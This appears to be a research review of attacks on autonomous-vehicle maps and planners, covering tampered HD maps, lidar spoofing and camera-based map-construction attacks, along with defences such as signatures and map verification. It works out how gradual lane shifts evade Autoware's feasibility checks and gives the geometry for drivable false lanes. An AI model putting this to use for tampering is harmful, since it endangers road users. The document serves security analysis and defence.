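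The centerline result is hard to judge because the paper shows it only in a figure comparing the car's path with and without a centerline. The paper gives no Fréchet distance for it, and the text does not state the number of runs or how far the car went into the opposing lane. The result also doesn't confirm that gradual changes work better than abrupt ones, because the team added a centerline, extended the lane and smoothed the transition at the same time. Any of these changes could explain why this car kept driving and the one in the 5.0-meter lane did not.

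### What the test leaves open

In the test, a false lane shape in the map moved both the planned path and the car. This main result is fairly solid because it follows from how Autoware builds its path, and the measured deviations grow at the rate the midpoint rule predicts. The exact size of the effect is less certain because the figures come from one lanelet at one intersection, with one driving system and one simulator.

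The team also did not show that the altered map causes accidents. According to the method section, they planned to assess whether the car crosses lane boundaries or enters oncoming traffic, but the results for the widened lanes include only distances. The paper describes no other vehicles in the simulation. Autoware would probably brake for an oncoming car that its sensors detected, as it does for other obstacles, so a collision would depend on how early it detected the car and how fast both vehicles were going.

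It is also unclear how far the results apply to other systems. Sato and colleagues expect similar weaknesses in Apollo and other systems that plan from stored lanes. The basic effect probably carries over, but the half-width rule depends on Autoware calculating its path from the lane boundaries. nuPlan's map, for instance, stores centerlines directly, so moving only a boundary would not change PDM-Closed's path. An attacker would have to edit the centerline.

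No independent team appears to have repeated the test. Sato and colleagues had presented an earlier version in Japanese in Okinawa in March 2025, which also found that the deviation grows with the width of the lane. In October 2026, Sato and four colleagues presented a follow-up at a computer security symposium in Hamamatsu and won a student paper award. A news page from their laboratory, Waseda University's *Distinguished Paper Award (ICICS 2026)* (2026), lists the paper's title, which translates as "Systematization and end-to-end evaluation of HD map tampering attacks in autonomous driving", but gives no results. The closest work by other researchers is *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It concerns maps that the vehicle draws for itself, so it does not test whether a falsified stored map would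 have the same effect elsewhere.

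## Why an abrupt map change stops the vehicle and a gradual one moves it

In the Waseda simulation, the car stopped early in the lane the team had widened most, but it kept driving when a smooth false centerline led it toward oncoming traffic. Sato and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to change a lane gradually. They don't derive this conclusion, but basic vehicle geometry mostly supports it. Whether a car can follow a sideways shift in its lane depends more on the length of road the shift is spread over than on the size of the shift.

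### Offset, curvature and sideways acceleration

Let s be the distance along the true lane, and let the offset e(s) be the sideways distance from the true centerline to the centerline in the altered map. The slope e′ shows how far the false line points away from the lane's direction, and the second derivative e″ shows how sharply it bends relative to the lane.

The curvature κ of a bend is 1 divided by its radius. On a straight road, κ is approximately e″(s) as long as the slope e′(s) is small. On a road that already bends, e″(s) adds to the road's own curvature or subtracts from it, so an edit that is drivable on a straight road may be undrivable in a tight corner.

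Two properties of the car limit the curvature it can follow. One is how far its front wheels turn. Planners often calculate this with the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In this model, used for example by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform*, a steering angle δ and a distance W between the axles give

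κ = tan(δ) / W

A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 meters and a maximum steering angle of 35° can reach a curvature of at most 0.25 per meter, which is a circle with a radius of 4 meters. Driving more slowly does not let the car turn more tightly.

The other limit is grip, which does depend on speed. A car on a curve accelerates sideways by

a = v²κ

and the tires hold only while a stays below μg. For a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, this is about 6.9 m/s². It is the same rule that Bahari and colleagues used to set a maximum speed for their bent roads. Halving the speed cuts the sideways acceleration to a quarter.

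### One meter sideways over 5 meters and over 40

Suppose someone shifts the mapped centerline of a straight road 1 meter to the side over a length L, along half a cosine wave:

e(s) = ½ (1 − cos(πs/L)) for s from 0 to L

Differentiating twice gives

e″(s) = π²/(2L²) · cos(πs/L)

The curvature is greatest at the two ends of the shift, where it equals π²/(2L²). The table compares two lengths for the example car at a steady 10 m/s (36 km/h).

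| | L = 5 m | L = 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Largest angle to the lane | 17° | 2° |
| Peak curvature | 0.197 per m | 0.0031 per m |
| Tightest radius | 5.1 m | 324 m |
| Steering angle needed | 29° to each side | 0.5° to each side |
| Time to steer from one side to the other | 0.5 s | 4 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 19.7 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| Final distance from the true lane center | 1 m | 1 m |

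The shift over 5 meters is within the car's steering range but needs almost three times the available grip. The shift over 40 meters produces an acceleration of about 3% of gravity, which passengers would hardly notice. Making the shift 8 times as long reduces the acceleration by a factor of 64 and still moves the car to the same wrong position.

For a shift of A meters, the peak acceleration is A times as large. The shortest shift that the tires can manage is therefore

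L_min = πv · √(A / (2μg))

For a 1-meter shift, this gives 8.5 meters of road at 10 m/s and 17 meters at 20 m/s, or 0.85 seconds of driving in both cases. The length grows with the square root of the shift, so a shift four times as large needs only twice the length. An attacker with a long enough stretch of road can therefore move a lane far without making the path hard to drive.

The half-cosine is a simplification. Its curvature jumps from zero to its peak at the start, so the front wheels would have to turn instantly by half a degree for the 40-meter shift and by 29° for the 5-meter one. A real steering system can turn the wheels half a degree almost at once, but not 29°.

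### What a planner can do with the abrupt shift

A planner need not follow the 5-meter shift exactly. Autoware, for example, first smooths the path. According to Autoware's *Elastic band*, this step brings each point closer to a straight line with its two neighbors and limits how far each point can move sideways. With points a meter apart, the sharpest part of the 5-meter shift puts a point about 8 centimeters from the midpoint of its neighbors. In the 40-meter shift this distance is 1.5 millimeters, so smoothing would hardly change the path.

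Stretching the abrupt shift from 5 to 10 meters requires moving no point by more than 0.2 meters, but it lowers the peak acceleration at 10 m/s from 19.7 to 4.9 m/s², which is within the grip limit. Smoothing helps the attacker in this case, because it removes the sharp bends while the path still ends 1 meter off the true lane.

Apollo also smooths the line. Zhang and colleagues let each map point move a limited distance, partly to allow for map errors, and require the smoothed line to stay inside the lane boundaries. Like Autoware's smoothing, this can correct a point that is misaligned with its neighbors but not a whole lane that has moved.

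After smoothing the path, Autoware adjusts it to suit how the vehicle can move. Autoware's *Model predictive trajectory* describes an optimization that uses the bicycle model and weighs closeness to the path against steering effort. The road boundaries are soft constraints, so the result may cross them with a penalty. In Apollo, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the path must stay within its permitted corridor, so a corridor that no path can satisfy would leave the optimization without a solution.

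According to Autoware's *Path optimizer* page, if the optimization fails or its result leaves the drivable area, the software reuses the previous trajectory and sets the speed to zero at the point where that trajectory first leaves the area. This is the most direct documented way for a badly shaped lane to stop the car, although the listed default settings turn off the option to stop at the edge of the drivable area. The planner also cannot drive some narrow roads because of approximations in its calculations, according to the same page.

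The path optimizer changes only the shape of the path, so a later stage has to limit speed to maintain grip. By default, Autoware's *Velocity Smoother* slows the car wherever the sideways acceleration would exceed 0.5 m/s², but not below 2.74 m/s (about 10 km/h). The 40-meter shift stays under this acceleration limit, so the car would not slow down. For the 5-meter shift, the car would brake to 2.74 m/s, where the sideways acceleration is about 1.5 m/s². Braking from 10 m/s at the documented limit of 2.5 m/s² takes about 19 meters, and the software plans up to 200 meters ahead. However, this stage does not slow the car for a sharp curve that appears directly in front of it.

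An abrupt change therefore doesn't always stop the vehicle. If the planner slows down in time, the car can follow the 5-meter shift slowly and end up 1 meter off its lane. If the shift is shorter than about 4.4 meters, the bend is too tight for the example car's steering at any speed, and the planner must cut the corner or stop.

The last stage checks the finished trajectory. According to Autoware, its planning validator by default reports an invalid trajectory but sends it on unchanged. The report could still cause a stop, because other parts of the system can respond to hazardous events with an emergency stop or a pull-over. One check has a stricter default: if the trajectory near the car shifts sideways by more than 0.5 meters from one planning cycle to the next, the validator repeats the last valid trajectory and brakes gently to a stop. This check would probably not detect a tampered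 lane, since the map file returns the same false line in every cycle.

### Which stage stopped the car in the simulation

The published evidence does not show which stage stopped the car in the 5.0-meter lane, and any of the mechanisms above could be responsible.

The geometry narrows the possible causes slightly. Lack of grip is unlikely at the start of the lanelet, because the car set off from just in front of it and would still have been moving slowly. A bend too tight for the steering and a path that left the drivable area are more plausible causes. If all four altered lanes changed width over the same distance, the added curvature grew in proportion to the shift of the midline and was only a third higher in the 5.0-meter lane than in the 4.5-meter lane, which the car drove to the end. A limit could lie between those two curvatures, but the paper does not show that one did.

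Tests of another planner, OpenPlanner 2.5, showed a similar pattern with false positions instead of false maps. For a planner, a lane shifted a meter to the left is much the same as a car shifted a meter to the right. In *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues suddenly changed the position the planner received while its car was overtaking another vehicle. They ran each sideways offset 100 times in a simple simulator.

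| Sideways offset | Completed the maneuver | Collided | Braked in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (300 runs) | 51.6% | 4.6% | 19% |
| Smallest, about 20 to 25 cm | 24% | 24% | 34% |
| Middle | 2% | 5% | 81% |
| Largest, about 1 m | 0% | 13% | 74% |

The smallest of the three offsets caused the most collisions and the fewest stops, while the larger two mostly left the car braking or stuck in the passing lane. These results are only loosely comparable with the map example, because all the offsets were sudden and differed only in size. The planner also failed in almost half of the runs without any attack. Still, the results suggest that a stop is not the worst outcome.

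### Why feasibility checks pass the gradual shift

The 40-meter shift passes any reasonable feasibility check because it is an easy path to drive. Stricter limits would not help much, because a limit low enough to reject a lateral acceleration of 0.31 m/s² at 10 m/s would also reject every ordinary curve with a radius under 324 meters.

The default limits in Autoware's trajectory checker are much looser than that. They allow a curvature of 2.0 per meter (a radius of half a meter), a steering angle of 81° and a sideways acceleration of 9.8 m/s². At a steady 10 m/s, the 5-meter shift breaks only the acceleration limit. Shifts between about 7.1 and 8.5 meters long would stay within that limit too, although they need more grip than a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 provides. Developers can tighten these settings for their own vehicles.

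The checker also limits sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, to 7.0 m/s³, but Autoware notes that the implementation leaves out the part of the formula containing the change in curvature. The remaining part is proportional to the car's forward acceleration, so at constant speed the calculated jerk is zero for any path. With the full formula, the limit should be a good test for abrupt changes, since the 5-meter shift reaches more than 100 m/s³ and the 40-meter shift only about 0.2.

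Autoware's newer *Trajectory safety filter* has a stricter steering limit and removes candidate trajectories that turn the wheels faster than 0.3 radians per second. The 5-meter shift would fail because it needs about 2 radians per second on average, while the 40-meter shift would pass easily.

The filter also removes trajectories that would leave all mapped lanelets within the next three seconds. It takes these lanelets from the same map that supplied the path, so it doesn't check the car's position against the real road. The drivability checker from CommonRoad, a benchmark suite for motion planning, has a similar road-compliance test, which checks whether the vehicle stays within the road network it is given. If someone moves the outermost lane inward on the map, a trajectory along the true lane could lie outside every lanelet. The filter would then remove the correct trajectory and keep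 the false one.

The planner's own measure of error has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' method minimizes l(s), the car's distance from the smoothed guide line. A car that follows a false guide line exactly has l(s) = 0, the best possible value, even when its offset e(s) from the true lane is a meter or more. The planner can't calculate e(s) because it has no separate record of where the true lane is.

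### Limits on size and limits on smoothness

Researchers and developers restrict map changes in two ways. A size limit caps how far each point may move, |e(s)|, and a smoothness limit caps how sharply the offset may bend, |e″(s)|. A change can satisfy either limit and violate the other. The table uses a size limit of 0.5 meters and a smoothness limit equivalent to 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 10 m/s.

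| Change to a straight road | Peak sideways acceleration | Size limit | Smoothness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points 2 m apart, moved 0.1 m left and right in turn | About 10 m/s² | Passes | Fails |
| 1 m shift over 5 m | 19.7 m/s² | Fails | Fails |
| 0.4 m shift over 40 m | 0.12 m/s² | Passes | Passes |
| 3.5 m shift over 60 m | 0.48 m/s² | Fails | Passes |

The zigzag moves no point by more than the width of a hand, but a car following it exactly would lose its grip at 36 km/h. The 3.5-meter shift moves the car a full lane to the side, possibly into oncoming traffic, and is gradual enough that Autoware's default settings would not slow the car.

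An altered road looks plausible when it is smooth, because real roads bend gradually. Anyone who inspects only the altered map will therefore notice the zigzag much sooner than the missing 3.5 meters. A size limit keeps the altered road close to the original, but checking it requires a reference, such as an older version of the map or a measurement of the real road. A size limit also restricts how far from its lane a car that follows the map can end up, whereas a smoothness limit restricts only how abruptly it gets there.

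Apollo's documentation describes two separate constraints in its *reference line smoother*. The curve's pieces must join smoothly, with matching positions and first, second and third derivatives, and sampled points on the curve must stay within a set distance of the original line. The smoother applies both constraints to whatever line the map supplies, so they ensure a smooth curve close to the mapped lane, even if the mapped lane is false.

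### What can interrupt a smooth wrong path

The example assumes an empty road and a planner that gets its lane only from the map. On a road with traffic, Autoware can stop or slow the car for obstacles on its path. It also has an emergency brake that uses raw sensor points and should work even when localization or object detection fails. A false lane would not disable these functions, but they might act too late for a fast oncoming vehicle.

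Some protective functions do depend on the map, however. Autoware describes a module that checks for vehicles in other lanes when the car leaves its own lane, for example when a large vehicle takes a narrow turn. The module uses the mapped lanes to determine when the car has left its lane. If the map extends the car's lane into the opposing one, the module would probably treat the car as still in its own lane and take no action.

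Curbs can also stop a car on a wrong path, either because the sensors detect them or because the car hits them. In one of Roberts and colleagues' tests, the false position was off by about a meter along the road, and the car hit the curb and could not continue. A car that shifts toward the middle of the road meets no curb, and the painted line may be the only visible sign that it is off course. A vehicle that compares the lane lines in its camera image with the map could detect a 1-meter difference, even one that built up gradually, if the paint is visible and the software gives the camera enough weight.

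## Maps falsified through the vehicle's sensors, 2024 to 2026

The car in the Waseda simulation followed a false lane because someone had edited the stored map. When a vehicle builds its map while driving, an attacker has to mislead its sensors to falsify the map, which requires access to the roadside instead of a server. How long the error lasts depends on how much the software relies on its earlier results.

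### A map that drifted after the interference ended

In the February 2024 paper *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, Fukunaga and Sugawara tested lidar-based simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) software, which builds a map while finding the car's position on it. They simulated laser interference that added random false points to the lidar scans.

The map hardly changed when viewed from above, because the software had plenty of building features to align. The heights changed much more, because the software removes points on the road surface and has little to match in the sky. A road that sloped downhill at 5° appeared in the map as mostly flat after interference over 5 meters of driving, and as uphill after interference over 40 meters.

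Even the 5-meter interference caused the position estimate to diverge from the true position, though only after the interference had ended. The estimate left the lane roughly 70 meters further on and was 5 meters off to the side by the end of the 160-meter drive. The software aligns each scan with earlier ones, so a small error in one step carries over into the next. It can correct the accumulated error when the car returns to a place it has already mapped, but this car drove along a single road.

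A planner then used the false map and position to plan the next stretch. Its path pointed 3° away from the original plan and would have entered the opposite lane after 35 meters. At that distance, a 3° difference puts the vehicle about 1.8 meters to the side of its original path.

The evidence for the drift is stronger than the evidence for the turn into the opposite lane. The planner ran only at the end of the drive, so no simulated car entered that lane. The planner also ignored lane markings. It built its paths from random samples, so two plans for the same map could differ slightly, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The car had neither satellite positioning nor motion sensors to correct the estimate. Fukunaga and Sugawara suggest a tilt sensor as one defense, because it would show that the car is going downhill where the map shows a climb.

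### Why a false position has the same effect as a shifted map

A planner that follows a lane compares the car's estimated position with the mapped center of the lane. Let y be the car's true sideways position and c the true lane center. If the position estimate is wrong by b and the map is wrong by a, the planner steers until

y + b = c + a

The car then drives at a distance of

y − c = a − b

from the true center. With left as positive, a map shifted 1 meter to the left (a = 1, b = 0) puts the car 1 meter too far left. So does a correct map with a position estimate 1 meter too far to the right (a = 0, b = −1). If both errors are equal, they cancel out and the car stays in its lane. A self-built map can therefore drift harmlessly as long as the lanes and the position drift together.

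A car that estimates its position 5 meters too far along the road will turn 5 meters too early, just as it would if the map put the turn 5 meters too close. Tanaka and colleagues tested this in the complete Autoware system with a correct map, using the slowly moving false lidar points described earlier. With a position error of 4.9 meters, the car turned right too early and entered the opposing lane. With an error of 6.4 meters, it turned left onto the sidewalk, where it detected guardrails and plants and stopped. In both turns, it also failed to stop at the traffic light because its estimated position was already past the stop line.

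Combining lidar with motion sensors limited position errors. In the city scene, the largest error fell from 23.9 to 7.1 meters, but the largest error stayed above 7 meters in all four scenes.

A position error is equivalent to a map edit only in the offset it creates between car and lane. It shifts the whole map relative to one car, including stop lines and crossings, whereas someone who edits a stored map can shift a single lane.

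### How a fork becomes a straight road

Online map construction usually relies on cameras. MapTR, a widely used network, takes images from six cameras around the car and combines them into an overhead representation. From this it draws road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, each as a sequence of points, typically 20. The map usually reaches 30 meters ahead and behind, and 15 meters to each side.

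The network places each line using both the images and the other lines. This helps when a truck hides one curb of a straight road, because the opposite curb runs parallel to the hidden one. At a fork, however, one boundary turns away while the other continues straight, so the straight boundary gives little information about the position of the turning one.

Lou and colleagues found that networks tend to draw asymmetric roads as symmetric. They tested two networks, without any interference, on 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric scenes from the nuScenes dataset. VectorMapNet drew 60 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric and only 7 of the symmetric ones as asymmetric. MapTR made 31 errors of the first kind and 19 of the second.

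The training data is one likely cause, because only 24% of its frames were asymmetric. Lou and colleagues also found that the network's uncertainty about its drawings averaged 0.178 when it wrongly drew an asymmetric scene as symmetric, compared with 0.464 when it drew an asymmetric road. A planner that relied on the network's confidence would therefore get little warning of this error.

The team then disturbed the camera images with bright light or a printed pattern to produce two kinds of error. "Road straightening" removes a turn from the map. An "early turn" moves the boundary so that the turn seems to begin too soon.

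### Unreachable goals and unsafe trajectories

To measure the effect on planning, Lou and colleagues gave the maps to Hybrid A\*, a search method that looks for a low-cost path a car could drive. They used two measures:

- **Unreachable goal rate:** the share of frames in which the planner finds no valid trajectory to at least one of its goal points.
- **Unsafe planned trajectory rate:** the share of frames in which at least one planned trajectory crosses the true road boundary.

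An unreachable goal is a planner failure. An unsafe trajectory can be perfectly drivable, like the smooth wrong path on a tampered map.

Road straightening raised the unreachable goal rate from 27% to 44%, with either light or a printed pattern. Early turns raised the unsafe trajectory rate from 10% to 27% with light and to 21% with a pattern. The paper's abstract describes the 27% unsafe trajectory rate as an increase, but its results show that the rate rose by 17 percentage points to reach 27%.

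The unsafe trajectories came with only a small loss of map accuracy. The usual measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a line as correct if its average distance from the true line is small enough. With early turns, MapTR's score fell from 47.1 to about 44.5. Lou and colleagues stress that drops of 1 to 3% can lead to serious planning errors. In one comparison, a cruder search for harmful light lowered road-boundary accuracy slightly more than their method did but produced fewer unsafe trajectories (21% versus 27%).

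This is plausible because average precision covers all the lines in all the scenes, while a planner depends on the few meters of boundary where the vehicle turns. A mapped boundary can cut across the curb there and still be close enough to the true line on average to count as correct. High average precision is therefore weak evidence that a map is safe to drive on.

Newer networks had the same problem, with up to 39% unreachable goals and 31% unsafe trajectories. Adding lidar helped, but in GeMap, one of these networks, unreachable goals still rose from 15% to 27% and unsafe trajectories from 10% to 18%.

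All these rates are for single frames chosen at forks, merges and similar places, so 44% is not the share of drives that would fail. A moving car continually redraws its map, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car passes the source of the interference.

### Trials on a real vehicle, and retraining

Lou and colleagues repeated the test with a real vehicle at eight asymmetric places on closed roads. The table gives the number of places where the network drew the false shape.

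| False shape | No interference | Light | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightened road | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Early turn | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The network mapped one road as straight even without interference, so the light caused at most seven of the eight errors. The early-turn count includes a case in which the boundary was missing altogether. In another trial, ordinary traffic caused the false straight road when a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of the turn. The test vehicle only recorded images for the network and did not use the false maps to drive.

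As a defense, the team trained MapTR for ten more rounds on asymmetric scenes.

| Measure and interference | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable goals, light | 44% | 33% |
| Unreachable goals, pattern | 44% | 41% |
| Unsafe trajectories, light | 26% | 21% |
| Unsafe trajectories, pattern | 17% | 18% |

The paper doesn't explain why its "before" figures for unsafe trajectories differ slightly from its main results. Retraining clearly helped against light but did little against patterns. It also made the maps more accurate when there was no interference, so it is worth doing anyway. The paper gives no planning results for the retrained network on undisturbed images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 33% is due to the light.

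### When another boundary restores the turn

Some of these attacks failed because the network reconstructed the turn from a boundary that was still visible. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, August 2026), by several members of the same group, calls this the cross-boundary compensation effect. At a fork, for example, the side road has two curved edges. If interference hides one, the other still shows that the road turns.

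Using information from one line to predict another therefore causes the symmetry error but sometimes prevents it. Hu and colleagues tested this by also disturbing a second boundary, but only where that made the map worse. The table compares results for undisturbed images, images disturbed at one point, and their method, which disturbs up to two points.

| Network | Unreachable goals: none / one / up to two | Unsafe trajectories: none / one / up to two |
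|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26% / 40% / 51% | 13% / 26% / 32% |
| MapTR | 27% / 44% / 55% | 10% / 27% / 30% |
| DAMap | 26% / 41% / 53% | 14% / 25% / 33% |

The second point raised the rate of unreachable goals by 11 or 12 percentage points but the rate of unsafe trajectories by only 3 to 8. The increase supports the explanation, although disturbing more of the image might do some harm wherever the second point is placed. A second point on an unrelated part of the road would have been a useful control, but the paper's results don't include one.

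The clearest example of a small map error with a large effect came from the early-turn test, where a disturbance at one point lowered MGMap's average precision by only 0.8 points but doubled its unsafe trajectory rate from 13% to 26%.

The method uses near-infrared light, which people can barely see but many camera sensors record. The test vehicle's cameras had no infrared-blocking filter, an obvious defense that Hu and colleagues did not test. In their real-world trial, the network produced both kinds of false shape, but the vehicle again only recorded images.

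### Shadows and wet roads

Bright lights and printed patterns leave traces that software can look for. In May 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues asked in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* whether ordinary-looking changes to a scene could also mislead the network. Their method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on real driving scenes to regenerate real camera images with slightly different shadows, moisture or road texture. It instructs the generator to keep the road layout, then uses full access to MapTR's internals to find the versions that produce the worst map.

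MIRAGE and ordinary pixel noise were each tested at removing real road boundaries from the map and at adding false ones, on 100 nuScenes scenes per task. MIRAGE cut boundary detections by 57.7%, from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. Pixel noise cut them by more (72%), but only MIRAGE added false boundaries, an average of 1.88 per scene.

Wang and colleagues used an A\* planner, which searches a grid for the lowest-cost path, and report that removing boundaries corrupted 96% of planned trajectories. They counted a trajectory as corrupted if its cost rose at all, even if the path stayed on the road. A printed pattern that suppressed only 19% of detections scored 95% on the same measure. The 96% is therefore not comparable with the unsafe trajectory rates above, although the paper also calls it an unsafe trajectory rate.

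The off-road and false-stop rates are more informative. When boundaries were removed, 52% of paths left the road, compared with 15% when false boundaries were added. The false-stop rate was 33% in both cases, but not all of these cases are stops. The rate includes paths that end more than 5 meters before the goal and paths that swerve more than 3.5 meters from the original.

### How realistic the images are, and whether cleaning them helps

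Two AI models judged 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images to be realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the unaltered photos and 52% and 28% of the images with pixel noise. No people rated the images, and the two models often disagreed about individual ones, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

A realistic image may also show a scene that could not exist, because the method doesn't require a shadow to line up between the front and side cameras as a real one would. In a small trial on a closed road, rough hand-drawn copies of the patterns changed MapTR's map, but not exactly as intended. The map lost the lane divider, kept both road boundaries, and included a pedestrian crossing that did not exist.

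Wang and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning the images before they reach the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter smooths out isolated pixels, and DiffPure adds noise and then reconstructs the picture with an image generator. The table shows the average number of boundaries detected per scene.

| Images | No cleaning | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
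| Boundaries removed by pixel noise (originally 8.14) | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Boundaries removed by MIRAGE (originally 8.14) | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| Boundaries added by MIRAGE (originally 8.97) | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

The median filter restored 81% of the boundaries lost to pixel noise but only 36% of those lost to MIRAGE. DiffPure removed about three quarters of the added boundaries but restored only a third of the missing ones. These filters remove unnatural detail, and shadows contain little of it. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether shadows match the position of the sun, comparing successive frames, or training networks on more varied road surfaces, but tested none of these methods.

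### Flickering maps without an attacker

MapTR also makes many errors on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues found at least one missed boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 nuScenes samples, though most of the misses were small gaps that a planner could ignore. In the samples with the worst errors, about a quarter of the planned paths left the road.

Errors that come and go are a separate problem. Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, compared maps drawn a frame or two apart by 42 networks and variants. They scored each line with

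stability = presence × (0.7 × location + 0.3 × shape)

The presence score is 1 if the network detects the line in both frames or in neither, and 0.5 if it detects the line in only one. The location score falls as the line moves between frames, and the shape score falls as its curvature changes. The table gives the overall scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
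| MapTR | 44.1 | 71.6 |
| MapTR with information from earlier frames | 51.3 | 66.6 |
| HRMapNet | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.3 | 91.9 |
| MapTracker | 76.0 | 90.4 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to stability. HRMapNet is more accurate than StreamMapNet but much less stable, and this version of MapTR became more accurate but less stable when given information from earlier frames. The stability scores are hard to convert to meters because the paper's formula for location doesn't match its description. A network can also score well on stability by making the same mistake in every frame.

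Shan and colleagues include a drawing of a car that steers toward the curb because the lane divider vanishes from its map while it is overtaking. Their benchmark evaluates maps, not driving. A planner might catch some of these errors. For example, Autoware's check for sudden sideways jumps between planning cycles could react to a boundary that shifts back and forth by more than half a meter.

The most stable networks in the comparison carry information over from earlier frames, but such memory could also preserve a false boundary after the interference ends. The drift in the 2024 lidar test shows how an error can persist when software builds on its own earlier results. None of the attack studies measured how long a false boundary lasts in a network with this kind of memory.

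### Search planners, VAD and a full driving stack

The planners in these tests differ so much that their failure rates can't be ranked against one another.

| Planner | What was false | Reported effect | Did the plan move a car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A\*, in Lou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues | Map drawn from cameras | Up to 55% unreachable goals, up to 33% unsafe trajectories | No |
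| A\*, in Wang and colleagues | Map drawn from cameras | Up to 52% of paths off the road, 33% false stops | No |
| VAD, in Lou and colleagues | Camera images | Average path error rose from 0.77 to 3.71 m | No |
| VAD, in Wang and colleagues | Camera images | Path moved by 0.54 m on average | No |
| Autoware, in Tanaka and colleagues | Position on a correct map | Car entered the opposing lane or the sidewalk | Yes, in simulation |

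The two search planners find a path through a single map. The tests clearly show how a particular map error changes that path, but they don't cover how a car would control its speed, react to traffic or correct its course when the next map arrives.

VAD is a neural network that takes camera images, draws a map from them, and plans a path for the next three seconds. The two studies that tested VAD got different results partly because they used different tests. Lou and colleagues applied their own attacks to VAD and used a standard measure of path error. Wang and colleagues gave VAD images designed to mislead MapTR and measured how far VAD's planned path moved from the one it made with unaltered images. In Lou and colleagues' test, all four combinations of interference and false shape gave an error of about 3.7 meters. A general breakdown seems more likely than VAD following the false boundaries,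 because a straightened road and an early turn should then have produced different errors.

Only the Autoware test shows how a complete system responds to the error. Obstacle detection stopped the car on the sidewalk, which a search planner without live sensors could not have done. But the system also ran a traffic light, a failure that neither search-planner measure would count. A false camera-drawn map could lead to either outcome in a complete system, but none of these studies drove a car using such a map.

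## What can detect an altered map

A planner accepts a smooth false lane because the lane is easy to drive, so checks outside the planner have to find the error. These checks can establish who issued the map file, whether its parts are consistent with each other, and whether it matches the road. They usually run in that order as the map data makes its way to a moving vehicle.

### Who issued the map

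Sato and colleagues at Waseda recommend digital signatures for map updates, though they don't describe a design. In the usual scheme, the publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The vehicle recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received and checks the signature against it with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one digit in transit, the check fails and the vehicle can refuse the update.

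The Waseda team edited a finished map file, and Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who edits maps on the download server. A signature check would detect both kinds of tampering, provided the publisher keeps the secret key on another machine.

A signature does not protect against data that was already false when the publisher signed it, because the vehicle still receives the file the publisher meant to send. A compromised supplier may hold a valid key, and false fleet observations or a malicious OpenStreetMap edit can end up in a correctly signed map.

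A map with a valid signature can also be out of date. Someone who controls the download could keep sending last year's map after crews have moved the lanes. A version number and an expiry date inside the signed file would make this harder, but a vehicle that loses contact with the server would then have to stop using its map when it expires.

Signatures are still worth having, partly because they help after someone discovers an alteration. If every contributing vehicle signs its observations, the map company can trace a false lane to the vehicles that reported it and discard their other reports.

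### Rules that a map must satisfy

The next kind of check looks only at the map. Maierhofer, Ballnath and Althoff (2023), in *Map Verification and Repairing Using Formalized Map Specifications*, wrote 54 rules in formal logic and software that tests a map against them. One rule concerns lanes that follow each other:

for all lanelets l₁ and l₂: if l₁ lists l₂ as its successor, then end(l₁) = start(l₂)

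The software tests the condition on every pair of lanelets and records the pairs that break it. Other rules require that parallel neighbors share a boundary, that a lane's left and right boundaries never cross, and that a traffic sign stands within 10 meters of a lane it applies to.

Only 47 of 671 public maps from the CommonRoad benchmark satisfied all the rules. The software found 9,125 errors in about 1,740 kilometers of lanes, in just under half an hour of computing time. The most common errors were mismatched boundaries between neighboring lanes, signs too far from their lanes, and lanes that did not quite meet. These are research maps, and the software compares points for exact equality, so the result is weak evidence of how many commercial maps contain dangerous errors.

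Maierhofer and colleagues' software also repaired all 624 faulty maps. Automatic repair is useful for accidental errors but risky when someone has tampered with the map. Where two neighboring lanes disagree about their common boundary, the repair replaces both versions with their average. Suppose an attacker moves the boundary by 1 meter in one lane's entry but not in the other's. The rule detects the mismatch, but after the repair the boundary is half a meter off in both entries, and the map passes the check. The software returns a list of the errors along with the repaired map, but someone has to read it and look for the cause.

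### Thirty defects found out of thirty

Two later papers by a group in Clausthal, Germany, extend this software. In *LLM-Assisted Tool for Joint Generation of Formulas and Functions in Rule-Based Verification*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o draft rules about height, which a person then reviewed. They cover slopes that are too steep, sudden steps between lanes, and bridges with too little clearance. On 40 synthetic maps, the rules detected all three types of defect and raised no false alarms on the 10 clean maps.

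In May 2026, He et al. inserted 30 known defects into a map of part of Braunschweig: ten lanes with missing heights, ten unrealistically narrow lanes, and ten lanes listed as their own successor. The software found all 30 and reported nothing else.

Each defect in the test directly violated a rule, such as the requirement that a height be a number. The perfect score therefore shows that the rules, which He and colleagues describe as an initial set, work as written, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of error they cover.

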